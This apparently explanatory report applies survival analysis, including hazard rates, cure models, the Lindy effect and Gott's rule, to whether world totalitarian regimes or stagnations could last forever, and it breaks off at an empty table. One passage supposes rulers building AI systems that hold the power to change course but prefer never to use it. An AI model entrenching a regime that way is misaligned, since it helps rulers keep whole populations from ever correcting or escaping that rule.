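# Can a regime or a stagnation last forever? Exit rates and the mathematics of permanence

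## What does it mean to call a regime or a stagnation permanent?

Several writers on the long-term future fear that a totalitarian regime could rule the whole world forever, or that a stagnation, meaning a halt in scientific, technological and economic progress, could never end. A standard reply from probability theory is that if either condition has some constant chance of ending each year, however small, its expected duration is finite and the probability that it lasts forever is zero. How far this reply answers the fear depends on whether the chance stays constant and on what people mean by "permanent".

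The economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a totalitarian regime could last in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). By totalitarian he means a government that tries to remake human behaviour, typically with an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media and the economy. Caplan notes that ordinary dictatorships, which demand less, have been quite durable. The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in less than thirteen years. Caplan asks whether this was inherent or accidental. If it was inherent, he thinks totalitarianism probably doesn't count as a global catastrophic risk at all. He leans towards accident, for reasons involving succession and the example of freer countries. He gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge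 during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more.

Caplan's 5% estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease over the next thousand years, and rises to 25% if the number falls to one. Caplan admits that he is guessing. In a blog post for Econlib (2008), he repeated the 5% and added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect that crusades against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

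*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines stable totalitarianism as a totalitarian regime that lasts "many millennia, or even in perpetuity". Its rough estimate of the risk over the next century is about 0.3%, the product of three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that somebody tries, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds.

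The broader term is "lock-in", and the most careful definition comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and lock-in* (2022, republished by Forethought in 2023). An important feature of the future is locked in at some date if it was notably uncertain before that date and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. The definition covers both good and bad features, including human extinction. Their main claim is that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say little about how likely this is, so their claim doesn't conflict with Caplan's 5%.

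These works mostly discuss stagnation as something that accompanies a lasting regime. Caplan points out that a world government could stagnate without falling behind anybody, and that "avoid all change" is an easier rule for rulers to apply than "avoid the changes that threaten us". Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident about stability on Earth for millions of years because it is compatible with complete stagnation. Other writers treat stagnation as a danger in its own right. A University of Buckingham seminar notice for a talk by Stephen Davies classes as catastrophic any social change that permanently closes off future human flourishing and development. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), subtitled "Stagnation by Algorithm", concerns stagnation of belief. In its model, people and AI systems learn from one another, and once their mutual trust passes a threshold, the group settles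 on a false belief in every simulation. Lock-in there means the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, a stronger condition than Finnveden's. Irreversibility can be exact in a mathematical model. For a real society, the equivalent claim would be that the chance of reversal is zero.

### Exit rates and survival probabilities

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before some event, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. In this report the event is called an exit, which means collapse or reform for a regime and the return of progress for a stagnation. The exit rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance of exit in the next short period, usually a year, given that no exit has happened yet. The survival probability, S(t), is the probability that the condition still holds after t years.

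Suppose a regime has a constant exit rate of 2% a year. Its chance of surviving the first year is 98%. Its chance of surviving two years is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, and its chance of surviving t years is 0.98^t.

| Years | Survival probability | Still standing, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 980 |
| 10 | 82% | 817 |
| 50 | 36% | 364 |
| 200 | 1.8% | 18 |

The exit rate is easy to confuse with the number of exits. Twenty of the thousand regimes fall in the first year and only about seven in the fifty-first. No regime has become safer: seven is 2% of the 364 that were left. If the rate did change with time, the calculation would need a separate factor for each year:

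S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

where h₁ is the exit rate in the first year, h₂ the rate in the second, and so on.

The expected duration is the average lifetime of the thousand regimes. Adding up the survival probabilities year by year, 1 + 0.98 + 0.96 + …, gives 50 years. But half of the regimes end within about 34 years, and just over a third reach 50. A few long-lived regimes raise the average above the typical lifetime, and the gap between the two can become enormous.

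We also need to specify whose probability this is, since nobody can run a thousand copies of a world government to measure it. In the Forethought text, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest imagining the forecast of a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but who still treats things like the weather as random. A person can then say "this institution is 50% likely to be very stable" without contradiction, because the 50% expresses their doubt about the exit rate, while "very stable" describes the rate itself.

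### Four claims under one word

A person who calls a regime permanent may be making any of four claims.

The strongest-sounding sense of "permanent" is strict permanence, which means the regime has a probability above zero of never ending. On a graph, S(t) would fall for a while and then level off above zero. In one respect this is weaker than it sounds, because a one-in-a-million chance of never ending would satisfy it.

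Calling a regime permanent can also mean that its expected duration is infinite. Any chance of never ending makes the average infinite, but the average can be infinite even when every regime is certain to fall. A possible example comes from *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz et al., 2026), which used yearly ratings of countries' political institutions from 1900 to 2021 to measure how long each country stayed in roughly the same configuration. The lengths of stay followed a power law with an exponent of about 1. At exactly 1, the chance that a stay outlasts t years is 1/t, so one stay in ten lasts more than ten years and one in a hundred lasts more than a century. Every stay ends, but the average length is infinite because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The infinite average calls for caution because it depends on extending the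 fitted curve beyond the 122 years of data, and an exponent slightly above 1 would make it finite.

Practical permanence is a high probability of lasting until some deadline that matters. Caplan's threshold of a thousand years is one such deadline. Finnveden's "permanent" lock-in of values also has a deadline, the end of the civilisation in question. The invented regime with a 2% annual exit rate has about two chances in a billion of lasting a thousand years. If its exit rate were one in ten thousand a year, that chance would be about 90%. Its expected duration would then be 10,000 years, but it would still have no chance of lasting forever.

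Finally, a condition may last until recovery is no longer possible. The deadline is then whatever event rules out recovery, whenever it happens. Davies's phrase about closing off future prospects fits this sense, as does 80,000 Hours' remark that people under stable totalitarianism would have "very little hope of recovery". Suppose that each year the invented regime has a 0.1% chance of doing damage that no successor could repair. In any year it is twenty times as likely to fall while recovery is still possible, so the damage comes first in about one case in twenty-one. If the exit rate were also 0.1%, the damage would come first about half the time, though the regime is certain to fall eventually in both cases.

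Toby Ord's definition of lock-in in *The Precipice* is close to this last claim: key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and his co-authors decline to use it because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. If rulers build AI systems that prefer to keep things as they are, those systems may have the power to change course but never use it. A definition based on probability handles that case. Its drawback, as they acknowledge, is that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze society's values from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and remains open to changing its mind.

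Much of the disagreement about permanence comes from switching between these claims. In his chapter, Caplan gives his 5% estimate for a regime that lasts a thousand years, and a few paragraphs later wonders whether "an eternity of totalitarianism" would be worse than extinction. 80,000 Hours uses "centuries or millennia", "indefinitely" and "in perpetuity" on a single page, and quotes Caplan's 5% as another estimate of the risk that it puts at 0.3%. The two estimates allow different periods for the regime to arise (a thousand years against roughly a century) and require it to last for different lengths of time. Caplan also requires a world government, while 80,000 Hours includes one large country lost to indefinite oppression. A reader can therefore infer very little from the gap between 5% and 0.3% about how far they disagree. Sceptics make the same switch when they answer Caplan by saying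 that nothing lasts forever. That rebuts strict permanence, but Caplan's estimate only requires the regime to last a thousand years.

### What counts as an exit

An exit rate depends on what counts as an exit, and the choice can change the rate severalfold even for one country under the same party over the same decades. The Soviet Union, for example, had seven leaders on the usual count between 1917 and 1991, which makes six changes of leader in 74 years, or about 8% a year. It replaced its constitution twice between 1924 and 1991, or about 3% a year. The ruling party lost power once, at the end, which gives 1.4% a year. One country supplies far too few events for a serious estimate.

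A change of values is harder to date. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers, so somebody who identifies the regime with Stalin's terror could date its exit to the 1950s. Caplan, however, says that Khrushchev kept the basic structure intact. In China, the Communist Party has held power since 1949, so there has been no exit if the regime is defined by its ruling party. On Caplan's account, China remained a dictatorship after Mao's death in 1976 but evolved from totalitarian to authoritarian. Anyone using China as evidence about the lifespan of totalitarianism therefore has to choose between counting a regime that ended after about three decades and one that has lasted more than seven and continues.

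When a regime is still standing at the end of the record, the observer knows only a minimum for its lifetime. Statisticians call this censoring. To map which kinds of regime are stable, Uhlig and colleagues placed each country on a plane with one axis running from autocracy to democracy, and counted an exit when the country moved more than a set distance from its starting point. A coup that replaces one general with another may not count as an exit by this measure. Uhlig and colleagues excluded from the average any case where the country had not moved that far before the data ended. This is a reasonable way to draw the map, but it discards some of the longest stays, so the averages probably understate how long the most stable regimes last.

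A global regime would also end if everyone living under it died. Finnveden and his co-authors would still count it as permanent, because they define permanence as lasting until the civilisation ends. An exit rate meant to measure the chance of escape should likewise exclude extinction, because counting it would make a regime look less permanent the more likely it was to kill everybody. Partial exits need a rule as well. If one province secedes from a world government and liberalises, the regime still rules most of humanity, but Caplan regards such a secession as a serious threat to it.

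Anyone who gives an exit rate for a stagnation has to say how much progress counts as ending it. A stagnant society might produce a new invention every few years and slip back each time, so counting a single invention as an exit gives a higher rate than requiring a generation of sustained growth.

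## Why does a constant chance of exit rule out permanence, and how fast must it fall?

Suppose a regime has the same chance p of ending every year. As in the earlier example with 2%, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^t. If p is above zero, then 1 − p is below one, so the chance of survival approaches zero as t grows. To last forever, the regime would have to survive every finite number of years, so its chance of lasting forever can't be greater than its chance of surviving t years, however large t is. Its chance of lasting forever is therefore zero.

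The expected duration takes one more step. Call it m. The regime gets the present year, and with probability 1 − p it enters the next year with exactly the prospects it had before, which means another m years on average. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, and solving for m gives 1/p. (This counts the year of the exit as a full year.)

That shortcut works because the regime's age does not affect its chance of falling. If the exit rate is constant, a regime that has stood for ten thousand years is as likely to fall next year as it was in its first. Statisticians call such a process memoryless, and Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* that only a constant exit rate has this property.

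| Yearly chance of exit | Mean duration | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 1 in 23,000 | less than 1 in 10^4,364 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | less than 1 in 10^434 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 years | 99.9% | 37% |

The 37% appears twice because a regime with a small constant exit rate always has about that chance of surviving to its mean lifetime. The argument offers little comfort about the regime in the bottom row, because it would almost certainly pass Caplan's thousand-year threshold, and its survival probability would take 4.6 million years to fall to 1%.

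### The rate doesn't have to be constant

A real regime's exit rate varies from year to year. Wars, famines and the deaths of leaders raise it, and a competent secret police lowers it. The argument still holds if the rate has a floor, a positive level f that it never falls below. Each year's chance of survival is then at most 1 − f, so the chance of surviving t years is at most (1 − f)^t, which goes to zero as before. The expected duration is at most 1/f years.

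A regime can be certain to fall eventually even if its annual risk has no floor above zero. Suppose a regime is safe except for one crisis year in each century, when it has a 1% chance of falling. Its chance of surviving n centuries is 0.99^n, so it is certain to fall eventually, and its expected duration is about 10,000 years. If the crises instead become rarer, with a 1% risk in year 1, year 10, year 100, year 1,000 and so on, and no risk in between, the regime has a 93% chance of lasting a million years and a 36% chance of lasting 10^100 years. It is still certain to fall eventually, because the crises never stop and each carries the same risk. To have any chance of lasting forever, the regime would have to make the crises themselves less dangerous.

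The formula also doesn't require the years to be independent. Each year's exit rate is the chance of exit given survival so far, so it already accounts for the effects of earlier years. The formula does assume that an exit is final. Eubanks (2008) states this condition explicitly in *Survival Strategies*, in an analysis he applies to anything from computer data to civilisations. A totalitarian government could fall and return a generation later, but the formula covers only one unbroken spell of its rule. The chance of a return would need a separate calculation.

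### The total hazard decides the matter

There is a single rule that covers every pattern of risk. Write h(t) for the exit rate at time t, treating time as continuous. Over a short interval dt, a fraction h(t)dt of the surviving regimes come to an end, so the survival probability changes at the rate

dS/dt = −h(t)S(t)

Dividing both sides by S(t) shows that the logarithm of S falls at the rate h(t). Adding up those falls from the start to time t gives

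S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

H(t) is the total hazard up to time t. An exit rate of 2% a year for fifty years gives a total hazard of 1, as does 1% a year for a hundred years, so the chance of survival is the same in both cases. The total hazard isn't a probability and can be greater than 1. A total hazard of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of survival, 0.7 leaves about 50%, 3 leaves 5%, and 10 leaves about 1 chance in 22,000.

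If the total hazard grows without limit, the survival probability goes to zero. If it levels off at a finite value H, the survival probability levels off at exp(−H), which is above zero. So a condition has a positive probability of never ending exactly when its total hazard over all time is finite.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same criterion to whether humanity can forever avoid destroying itself with its own technology. They find that survival is possible if and only if "cumulative risk", their name for the total hazard, is finite. In their model, the chance of catastrophe each year depends on the level of technology and is positive at every level. If technology stagnates, that chance stays constant, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. The 2025 version contrasts this approach with a literature in which stagnation is perfectly safe.

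On this model a stagnation can't be strictly permanent, but it may end in disaster rather than renewed progress. A constant chance of escape therefore doesn't make escape certain, as with the regime that might do irreparable damage before it falls.

### When time comes in whole years

If the yearly chances of exit are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the probability of never ending is the infinite product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…. This product is above zero if and only if no year's exit is certain and the yearly chances have a finite sum.

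Both halves of this have short proofs. Since 1 − h is never larger than exp(−h), the product of the first t factors is at most exp(−(h₁ + … + hₜ)). If the sum grows without limit, this bound goes to zero, and so does the product. If the sum is finite, then after some year the remaining chances add up to less than one half. The chance of an exit in any of those remaining years can't exceed the sum of their chances, so a regime that gets that far has a better than even chance of never ending. Only finitely many years come before that point, so the regime has a positive chance of getting through them all if none of them has a certain exit. A regime whose charter dissolves it on a fixed date fails this condition, because the factor for that year is zero, which makes the whole product zero.

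A regime that could fall in any year can still have some chance of lasting forever, if its chance of exit shrinks fast enough. Suppose the chance of exit is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on through the squares. The survival probability falls to 3/4, then 2/3, then 5/8, and approaches 1/2, so half of such regimes would last forever. This example disproves the claim, sometimes used to summarize the constant-rate argument, that the chance of lasting forever must be either zero or one.

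A regime can last forever only if its yearly chance of exit goes to zero, because the yearly chances must have a finite sum, and numbers with a finite sum shrink towards zero. Eubanks likewise writes that there is "no hope" of surviving forever unless the yearly survival probabilities rise towards one. But a vanishing exit rate isn't sufficient. Chances of 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on also shrink towards zero, yet the survival probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which comes to one in a thousand after 999 years and keeps falling to zero. An argument that a regime's rulers will keep making it safer, without limit, therefore doesn't show that it could be permanent unless it also shows that the chance of exit falls fast enough.

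(In continuous time, the rate at an instant doesn't even have to vanish. It could jump to a high level once a year forever, provided the jumps became brief enough quickly enough. The chance of exit over each whole year would still have to go to zero.)

### How fast is fast enough?

The usual test case is an exit rate that falls as a power of the regime's age. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, consider a risk of k·t^(−α), where t is time, k sets the scale and α sets how steeply the risk falls. They find that the total risk over all time is bounded when α is above 1 and unbounded when α equals 1. Their paper is mainly about reducing risk by making copies, but this result also applies to a regime without copies.

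An exponent of 1 is the dividing line because of how hazard adds up each time a regime's age doubles. If the exit rate is k/t, it halves with each doubling of age, but the next doubling takes twice as long, so every doubling adds the same hazard, about 0.69k. With k = 1, half of the regimes that reach 100 years fall before 200, half of those that reach 200 fall before 400, and so on without end. If the rate is proportional to 1/t^1.5, each doubling adds only about 71% as much hazard as the one before, so the total hazard is finite.

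The table below compares several paths the exit rate could follow over time. Every rate starts at 2% a year. The rows with powers of t add a constant to t, because the rate would otherwise be infinite at the start. This constant doesn't affect whether the total hazard is finite.

| Exit rate after t years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 1,000,000 years | Probability of never ending | Mean duration |
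|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 2% | 2 in a billion | less than 1 in 10^8,000 | 0 | 50 years |
| k/t with k = 2: 2/(100 + t) | 0.8% | 1 in 100 million | 0 | 100 years |
| k/t with k = 1: 1/(50 + t) | 4.8% | 1 in 20,000 | 0 | infinite |
| k/t with k = 0.5: 0.5/(25 + t) | 16% | 0.5% | 0 | infinite |
| 1/t^1.5: 0.02 × (50/(50 + t))^1.5 | 21% | 14% | 14% | infinite |
| Halves every 100 years | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% | infinite |
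| Halves every 35 years | 36% | 36% | 36% | infinite |

A rate that halves at fixed intervals eventually falls much faster than 1/t^1.5, but the rate that halves every century gives a lower chance of permanence. It falls more slowly over the first couple of centuries, when most of the hazard accumulates, and its steeper decline later makes little difference because little hazard remains by then.

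The k/t rows tend to be counterintuitive. With k at or below 1, the regime is certain to fall although its expected duration is infinite, as with the power law with an exponent of 1. For k = 1, the survival curve is 50/(50 + t), which goes to zero too slowly for its sum over the years to be finite. Schultheis and colleagues find the same threshold for an agent who discounts each reward in a stream by the chance that it will still be available. If that chance follows the same kind of survival curve with k at or below 1, a steady stream of rewards has infinite total value.

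Regimes with k = 1 have an infinite mean duration, but of a thousand such regimes, half are gone within 50 years, about ten are left after 5,000 years, and about one is left after 50,000. If we count only the first million years, the average duration is 495 years, and counting the first billion raises it to only 841. The earlier regime with a constant exit rate of one in ten thousand has a finite mean but a far better chance of lasting a thousand years, or ten thousand. Whether the mean is finite depends on the extremely distant future, so it is a poor guide to how long a regime will last on any timescale that people care about.

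There's no slowest decline that makes permanence possible. An exit rate of 1/(t ln t), where ln is the natural logarithm, falls slightly faster than 1/t but not fast enough to allow permanence. A regime with this rate that starts at t = e, or about 2.7 years, has a 7% chance of reaching a million years, and its chance of survival doesn't fall to 1% until about 10^43 years. Squaring the logarithm makes the total hazard finite, which gives the same regime a 37% chance of never ending. A few centuries of historical records couldn't distinguish these two rates.

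For somebody who fears a permanent regime, the size of the total hazard may also matter at least as much as whether it is finite. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures multiply the hazard rate by (1 + t)^(−2) while advancing technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. The total hazard is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is above 1, so a faster technology path can reduce the chance of permanent survival to zero. But even at k = 0.9, where the total hazard is 10, the chance of lasting forever is 1 in 22,000.

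### A rate that keeps halving

Consider the rate that starts at 2% a year and halves every century in more detail. It falls smoothly, so after t years it is 0.02 × 2^(−t/100). The total hazard is the starting rate times the halving time, divided by ln 2:

0.02 × 100 / 0.693 ≈ 2.89

The probability that such a regime never ends is exp(−2.89), or about 5.6%. Half of the total hazard falls in the first century, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. Only 24% of these regimes survive the first century, but those that reach their five-hundredth year have a 91% chance of lasting forever.

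If the rate halves every 35 years instead, the total hazard is about 1.01 and the chance of never ending is about 36%. For an even chance, the rate would have to halve about every 24 years, and for a 99% chance, about every four months. A low starting rate can substitute for a fast decline, because the total hazard depends only on the starting rate multiplied by the halving time. A regime that starts at 0.02% a year and halves its rate every 3,500 years also has a 36% chance of lasting forever.

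The result depends on details that a verbal description tends to leave out. Suppose the rate stays at 2% a year for the whole first century, drops to 1% for the second, then to 0.5%, and so on. This rate also halves every century, but the total hazard is now 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, which is 4, so the chance of never ending is 1.8% instead of 5.6%.

Medical statisticians use the smooth version, which they call the "defective Gompertz distribution". *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020) credits it to Cantor and Shuster (1992) and gives the general formula, in which a rate of α·exp(−βt) leaves a fraction exp(−α/β) who never experience the event. It is called defective because the chances of the event happening at each possible time add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the chance that it never happens. The ordinary Gompertz distribution has a rate that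 grows exponentially with age. *A new approach for Bayesian joint modeling of longitudinal and cure-survival outcomes* (2025) explains that it becomes defective when its shape parameter is negative. The rate then shrinks exponentially instead. Because the rate in the defective model can only fall, the model would fit badly for a dictatorship that is most fragile when its founder grows old, several decades after the start.

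Eubanks has a helpful way of expressing how much danger an endless future contains. Let P₁ be the probability of surviving the first year and P the probability of surviving forever. The "years at risk" are

y = ln P / ln P₁

Let y be the number of years at the first year's level of risk that would be as dangerous as the infinite future. If the exit rate is constant, y is infinite. Eubanks calls a sequence of yearly survival probabilities "survivable" if the chance of lasting forever is above zero, in which case y is finite. If each year's hazard is b times the previous year's, y = 1/(1 − b). In his example, b = 0.6, so surviving forever is as likely as surviving two and a half years at the initial risk.

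For the rate that halves every century, b is about 0.993 and there are about 145 years at risk, so the regime's total risk over all time is about the same as in 145 years at a constant 2%. For the rate that halves every 35 years, there are about 51 years at risk. Eubanks also considers yearly hazards proportional to 1/n^(1+ε), where n is the year and ε is a small positive number, and shows that the years at risk are then at least 1/ε. An ε of 0.01 gives more than a hundred years at risk, and a smaller ε can make the number as large as one likes while keeping it finite.

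All of these probabilities depend on the rate continuing to fall forever. If the regime whose rate halves every century also faces a constant risk of one in a million a year, its chance of surviving a thousand years hardly changes, because the added risk removes only a tenth of a percent of the survivors. But its chance of surviving a million years drops from 5.6% to 2.1%, its expected duration from infinity to about 56,000 years, and its chance of lasting forever to zero. Eubanks, and later Sandberg and Armstrong, likewise observe that when one risk can destroy every copy of something at once, reducing the other risks cannot make indefinite survival possible unless that shared risk goes to zero. A claim of strict permanence therefore has to cover every cause of exit, including those too rare for anyone to have seen.

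### Cure models

Survival analysis, in its standard form, assumes that everything ends. Schultheis and colleagues, for instance, list as a property of a survival function that it goes to zero as time goes to infinity. Fitting such a function to the lifespans of regimes can't show that no regime lasts forever, because the function already assumes it.

Statisticians use cure models when some subjects may never experience the event, in which case the survival curve levels off above zero. The name comes from medicine, where the event might be a relapse of cancer. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal Measurements and Time-to-event Outcomes Using BUGS* (2024) calls a survival curve "proper" if it falls to zero and "improper" if it levels off above zero. *A Bayesian Approach to Causal Cure Models* (2026) credits Boag (1949) and Berkson and Gage (1952) with the first cure models. Economists sometimes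 call them split population models, and reliability engineers call them limited-failure population models, according to *Continuously updated estimation of conditional hazard functions* (2025).

The original version is a mixture. A fraction c of the subjects are immune and the rest have an ordinary survival curve S_u(t), so the curve for the whole group is

S(t) = c + (1 − c)·S_u(t)

Suppose 10% of regimes can never fall and the other 90% have a constant exit rate of 2% a year. The group's exit rate starts at 1.8% a year and falls to about 1.1% after a century and about 0.04% after three centuries. It falls because the vulnerable regimes drop out, even though no regime becomes safer. The rate approaches zero fast enough for the total hazard to be finite.

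A second family, the promotion time cure models, builds the plateau into the curve for the whole population without dividing it into two groups. This changes what a probability of permanence means. In the halving example, each regime has a 5.6% chance of never ending. In the mixture, a regime's own chance is either zero or one, and 10% is the probability that an observer would assign to permanence without knowing which kind of regime it is.

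The mixture formula also applies to doubt about a single regime. Suppose somebody is 90% confident that a world government's exit rate would have a floor, and gives the remaining 10% to a declining rate with a total hazard of 1. They should give the government a 3.7% chance of lasting forever. They could put that chance at zero only if they were certain that the total hazard is infinite. The constant-rate argument shows what follows if the rate is constant or has a floor, but it doesn't show that either condition holds.

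A cure fraction is hard to estimate because, as Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, observation has to continue past the time by which all the vulnerable subjects would have had the event. Otherwise, the data can't show whether a subject who is still event-free at the end is immune or just slow. They illustrate this with one arm of a leukaemia trial that followed patients for up to 7.3 years. The full survival curve ends in a long plateau, with no events for over a year. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve is still stepping downwards and has no plateau. They also describe an analysis of six cancer trials, each at two follow-up times, in which the early estimates of mean survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

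Regimes present the same difficulty on a longer timescale. In the table of exit rates, the regime with a rate of 1/(50 + t) has a 4.8% chance of surviving a thousand years, and the one whose rate halves every century has a 5.6% chance. The first is certain to fall eventually, while the second has a 5.6% chance of lasting forever. If we watched a hundred regimes of each kind for a thousand years, about five of the first and six of the second would survive, which is too small a difference to tell the two kinds apart.

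Medical users of cure models don't usually mean "never" literally. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues point out that when the event includes death from any cause, nobody is immune, and the "cured" are the patients whose risk eventually becomes negligible. This is practical rather than strict permanence, and a good fit to the model is evidence only for the practical kind.

Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian reversals and democratic consolidation*, applies the same idea to democracies, separating those that survive because they are consolidated from those that survive only because circumstances are favourable. This lets him study separately what makes a democracy consolidate and when an unconsolidated one reverts to authoritarian rule. His later article *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) finds that new democracies consolidate against military coups but not against takeovers by their own elected leaders.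 A regime's risk of one kind of exit can thus fall almost to zero while its total hazard keeps growing because of another.

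## Does having lasted long show that a regime will last longer?

People often expect a regime that has lasted a long time to last a good while longer. If they are right, a regime's yearly chance of ending, its exit rate, falls with age. A regime can be permanent only if that rate falls towards zero. The best-known version of this expectation is the Lindy effect, in which expected remaining life grows in proportion to current age.

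The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. Goldman (1964), in *Lindy's Law*, reported a theory held by the show-business regulars there, that a television comedian's life expectancy depends on his total exposure. Unlike later versions, theirs held that more exposure meant a shorter career. A comedian who took on a weekly programme would soon be finished, while one who kept to guest spots might last into old age. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot reused the name in 1982 for the idea that a person's collected works will, on average, continue for as long as they already have. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, doubts that Goldman and Mandelbrot were describing the same thing. Nassim Taleb, in *Antifragile* (2012), extended the idea to everything without a natural upper limit on its life. By this rule, a book that has been in print for forty years should stay in print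 for another forty, and if it survives ten of those, its expected remaining time in print rises to fifty years.

### From the Lindy effect to an exit rate

Suppose that at every age t, a regime's expected remaining life is p times its age. Expected remaining life is the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by S(t), so

∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du = p·t·S(t)

Differentiating both sides gives −S(t) = p·S(t) + p·t·S′(t). The exit rate is −S′(t)/S(t), so

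h(t) = (1 + 1/p)/t

This is the k/t rate from the previous section, with k = 1 + 1/p. For Taleb's book, p is 1, so k is 2. A regime that has reached age t₀ has a (t₀/t)^k chance of reaching a later age t, which is a power law. Ord credits this result to Iddo Eliazar (2017). Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, use the same derivation to study how long signs of alien technology might last. Their exponent is one higher because it describes the probability density of lifetimes instead of the survival curve.

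Some writers define the effect by the median instead, so that half of all things of a given age last at least as long again. A rate of k/t has this property if k = 1. Ord points out that the two definitions conflict. With k = 2, the median remaining life is only 41% of the present age, and with k = 1, the mean remaining life is infinite.

On either definition, a regime that follows the pattern exactly has no chance of lasting forever, because a hazard rate of k/t adds up to infinity over time. This is already an assumption of the mean version, which sets a regime's expected remaining life at a finite multiple of its age. Any chance of lasting forever would make that expectation infinite.

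Ord also describes a broad Lindy effect, in which remaining life merely increases with age. Any steadily falling exit rate produces it, including one that falls fast enough for permanence, as in the regime whose exit rate halves every century. In that case, he notes, the chance of lasting forever increases with age. So finding that old regimes tend to outlast young ones would be compatible with permanence, but it wouldn't be much evidence for it without some measure of how fast the exit rate falls.

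### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott found a similar pattern through a different argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Gott takes the Copernican principle to mean that an observer probably isn't in a special place, because special places are by definition few. He applies the same idea to time.

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes Gott's account of how he came to the rule. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he gave himself a 50% chance of having arrived in the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case, the Wall would last between two years and eight months (a third of its age) and 24 years (three times its age) after his visit. It came down 20 years later, within that range.

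A regime's future is longer than Y times its past if the present falls within the first 1/(1 + Y) of its total lifespan. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in that lifespan, the chance of this is 1/(1 + Y).

In 1987 the Soviet regime was 70 years old. Gott's rule would have given it an even chance of lasting at least another 70 years, a 95% chance of lasting between 1.8 and 2,730 more years, and a 6.5% chance of lasting at least another thousand. It fell within four years, which had a chance of about 5% under the rule. The chance that a regime will last more than Y times as long as it already has shrinks to zero as Y grows, so the rule gives strict permanence a probability of zero. But a 6.5% chance of another thousand years is substantial for anyone worried about practical permanence.

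Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, gives a separate argument against anything lasting forever. The musical *Cats* was advertised as "Now and Forever". If it really ran forever, he says, nearly everybody who ever observed it would live in the extremely distant future and see a show almost as old as the universe. In 1993 the show was far younger than that, so its observers that year would have been very unusual. I don't think this argument works against an endless regime. Such a regime must have a seventieth year, and people living in that year could make the same argument and would be wrong. The argument also treats them as a random draw from everybody who will ever live under the regime, but infinitely many years can't have equal chances that add up to one.

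### What the rule ignores

Caves tests Gott's rule by imagining a prisoner who knows that poison gas will fill his cell 30 minutes after a timer starts. The prisoner wakes to find that the timer has been running for 20 minutes, so he has exactly ten left. Gott's rule would give him an even chance of at least 20 more.

Caves argues that Gott's reasoning is sound for an observer who knows that something is in progress but doesn't know its age. Learning the age rules out all total lifetimes shorter than that age. The observer should then rescale their earlier probabilities for the lifetimes that are still possible so that they add up to one, and the Copernican principle plays no further part. Gott's rule follows only if the observer's earlier probability for a total lifetime of T years was proportional to 1/T².

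Gott defends 1/T² by starting with a "vague prior" proportional to 1/T, which gives a lifetime of 10 to 100 years the same weight as one of 100 to 1,000. He then multiplies by another 1/T, because somebody observing a longer-lived thing at a random moment is less likely to find it at any particular age. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that longer-lived things are also more likely to be in progress when somebody looks, which cancels the second factor. Gott accepts the cancellation when the prior comes from data about similar things, but not when it expresses complete ignorance. Caves himself recommends the rule for a phenomenon with no identifiable time scales, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it seems and concerns how often we are that ignorant.

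For human institutions, Caves thinks we rarely are. He names the Soviet government as an example. Loyalty to such an institution and the people who run it change over a generation, or about 30 years, or over a human lifetime. To include a time scale τ while letting success breed success, he suggests the rate

h(t) = (1/t)·(t/τ)^β

Setting β to 0 gives Gott's rule, and setting it to 1 gives a constant rate of 1/τ. Caves applies this to the journal *Nature* with τ = 60 years and β = 1/2. The table uses the same values for a 70-year-old regime, though nobody has shown that they suit regimes.

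| Assumed exit rate | Another 70 years | Another 1,000 years | Another 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
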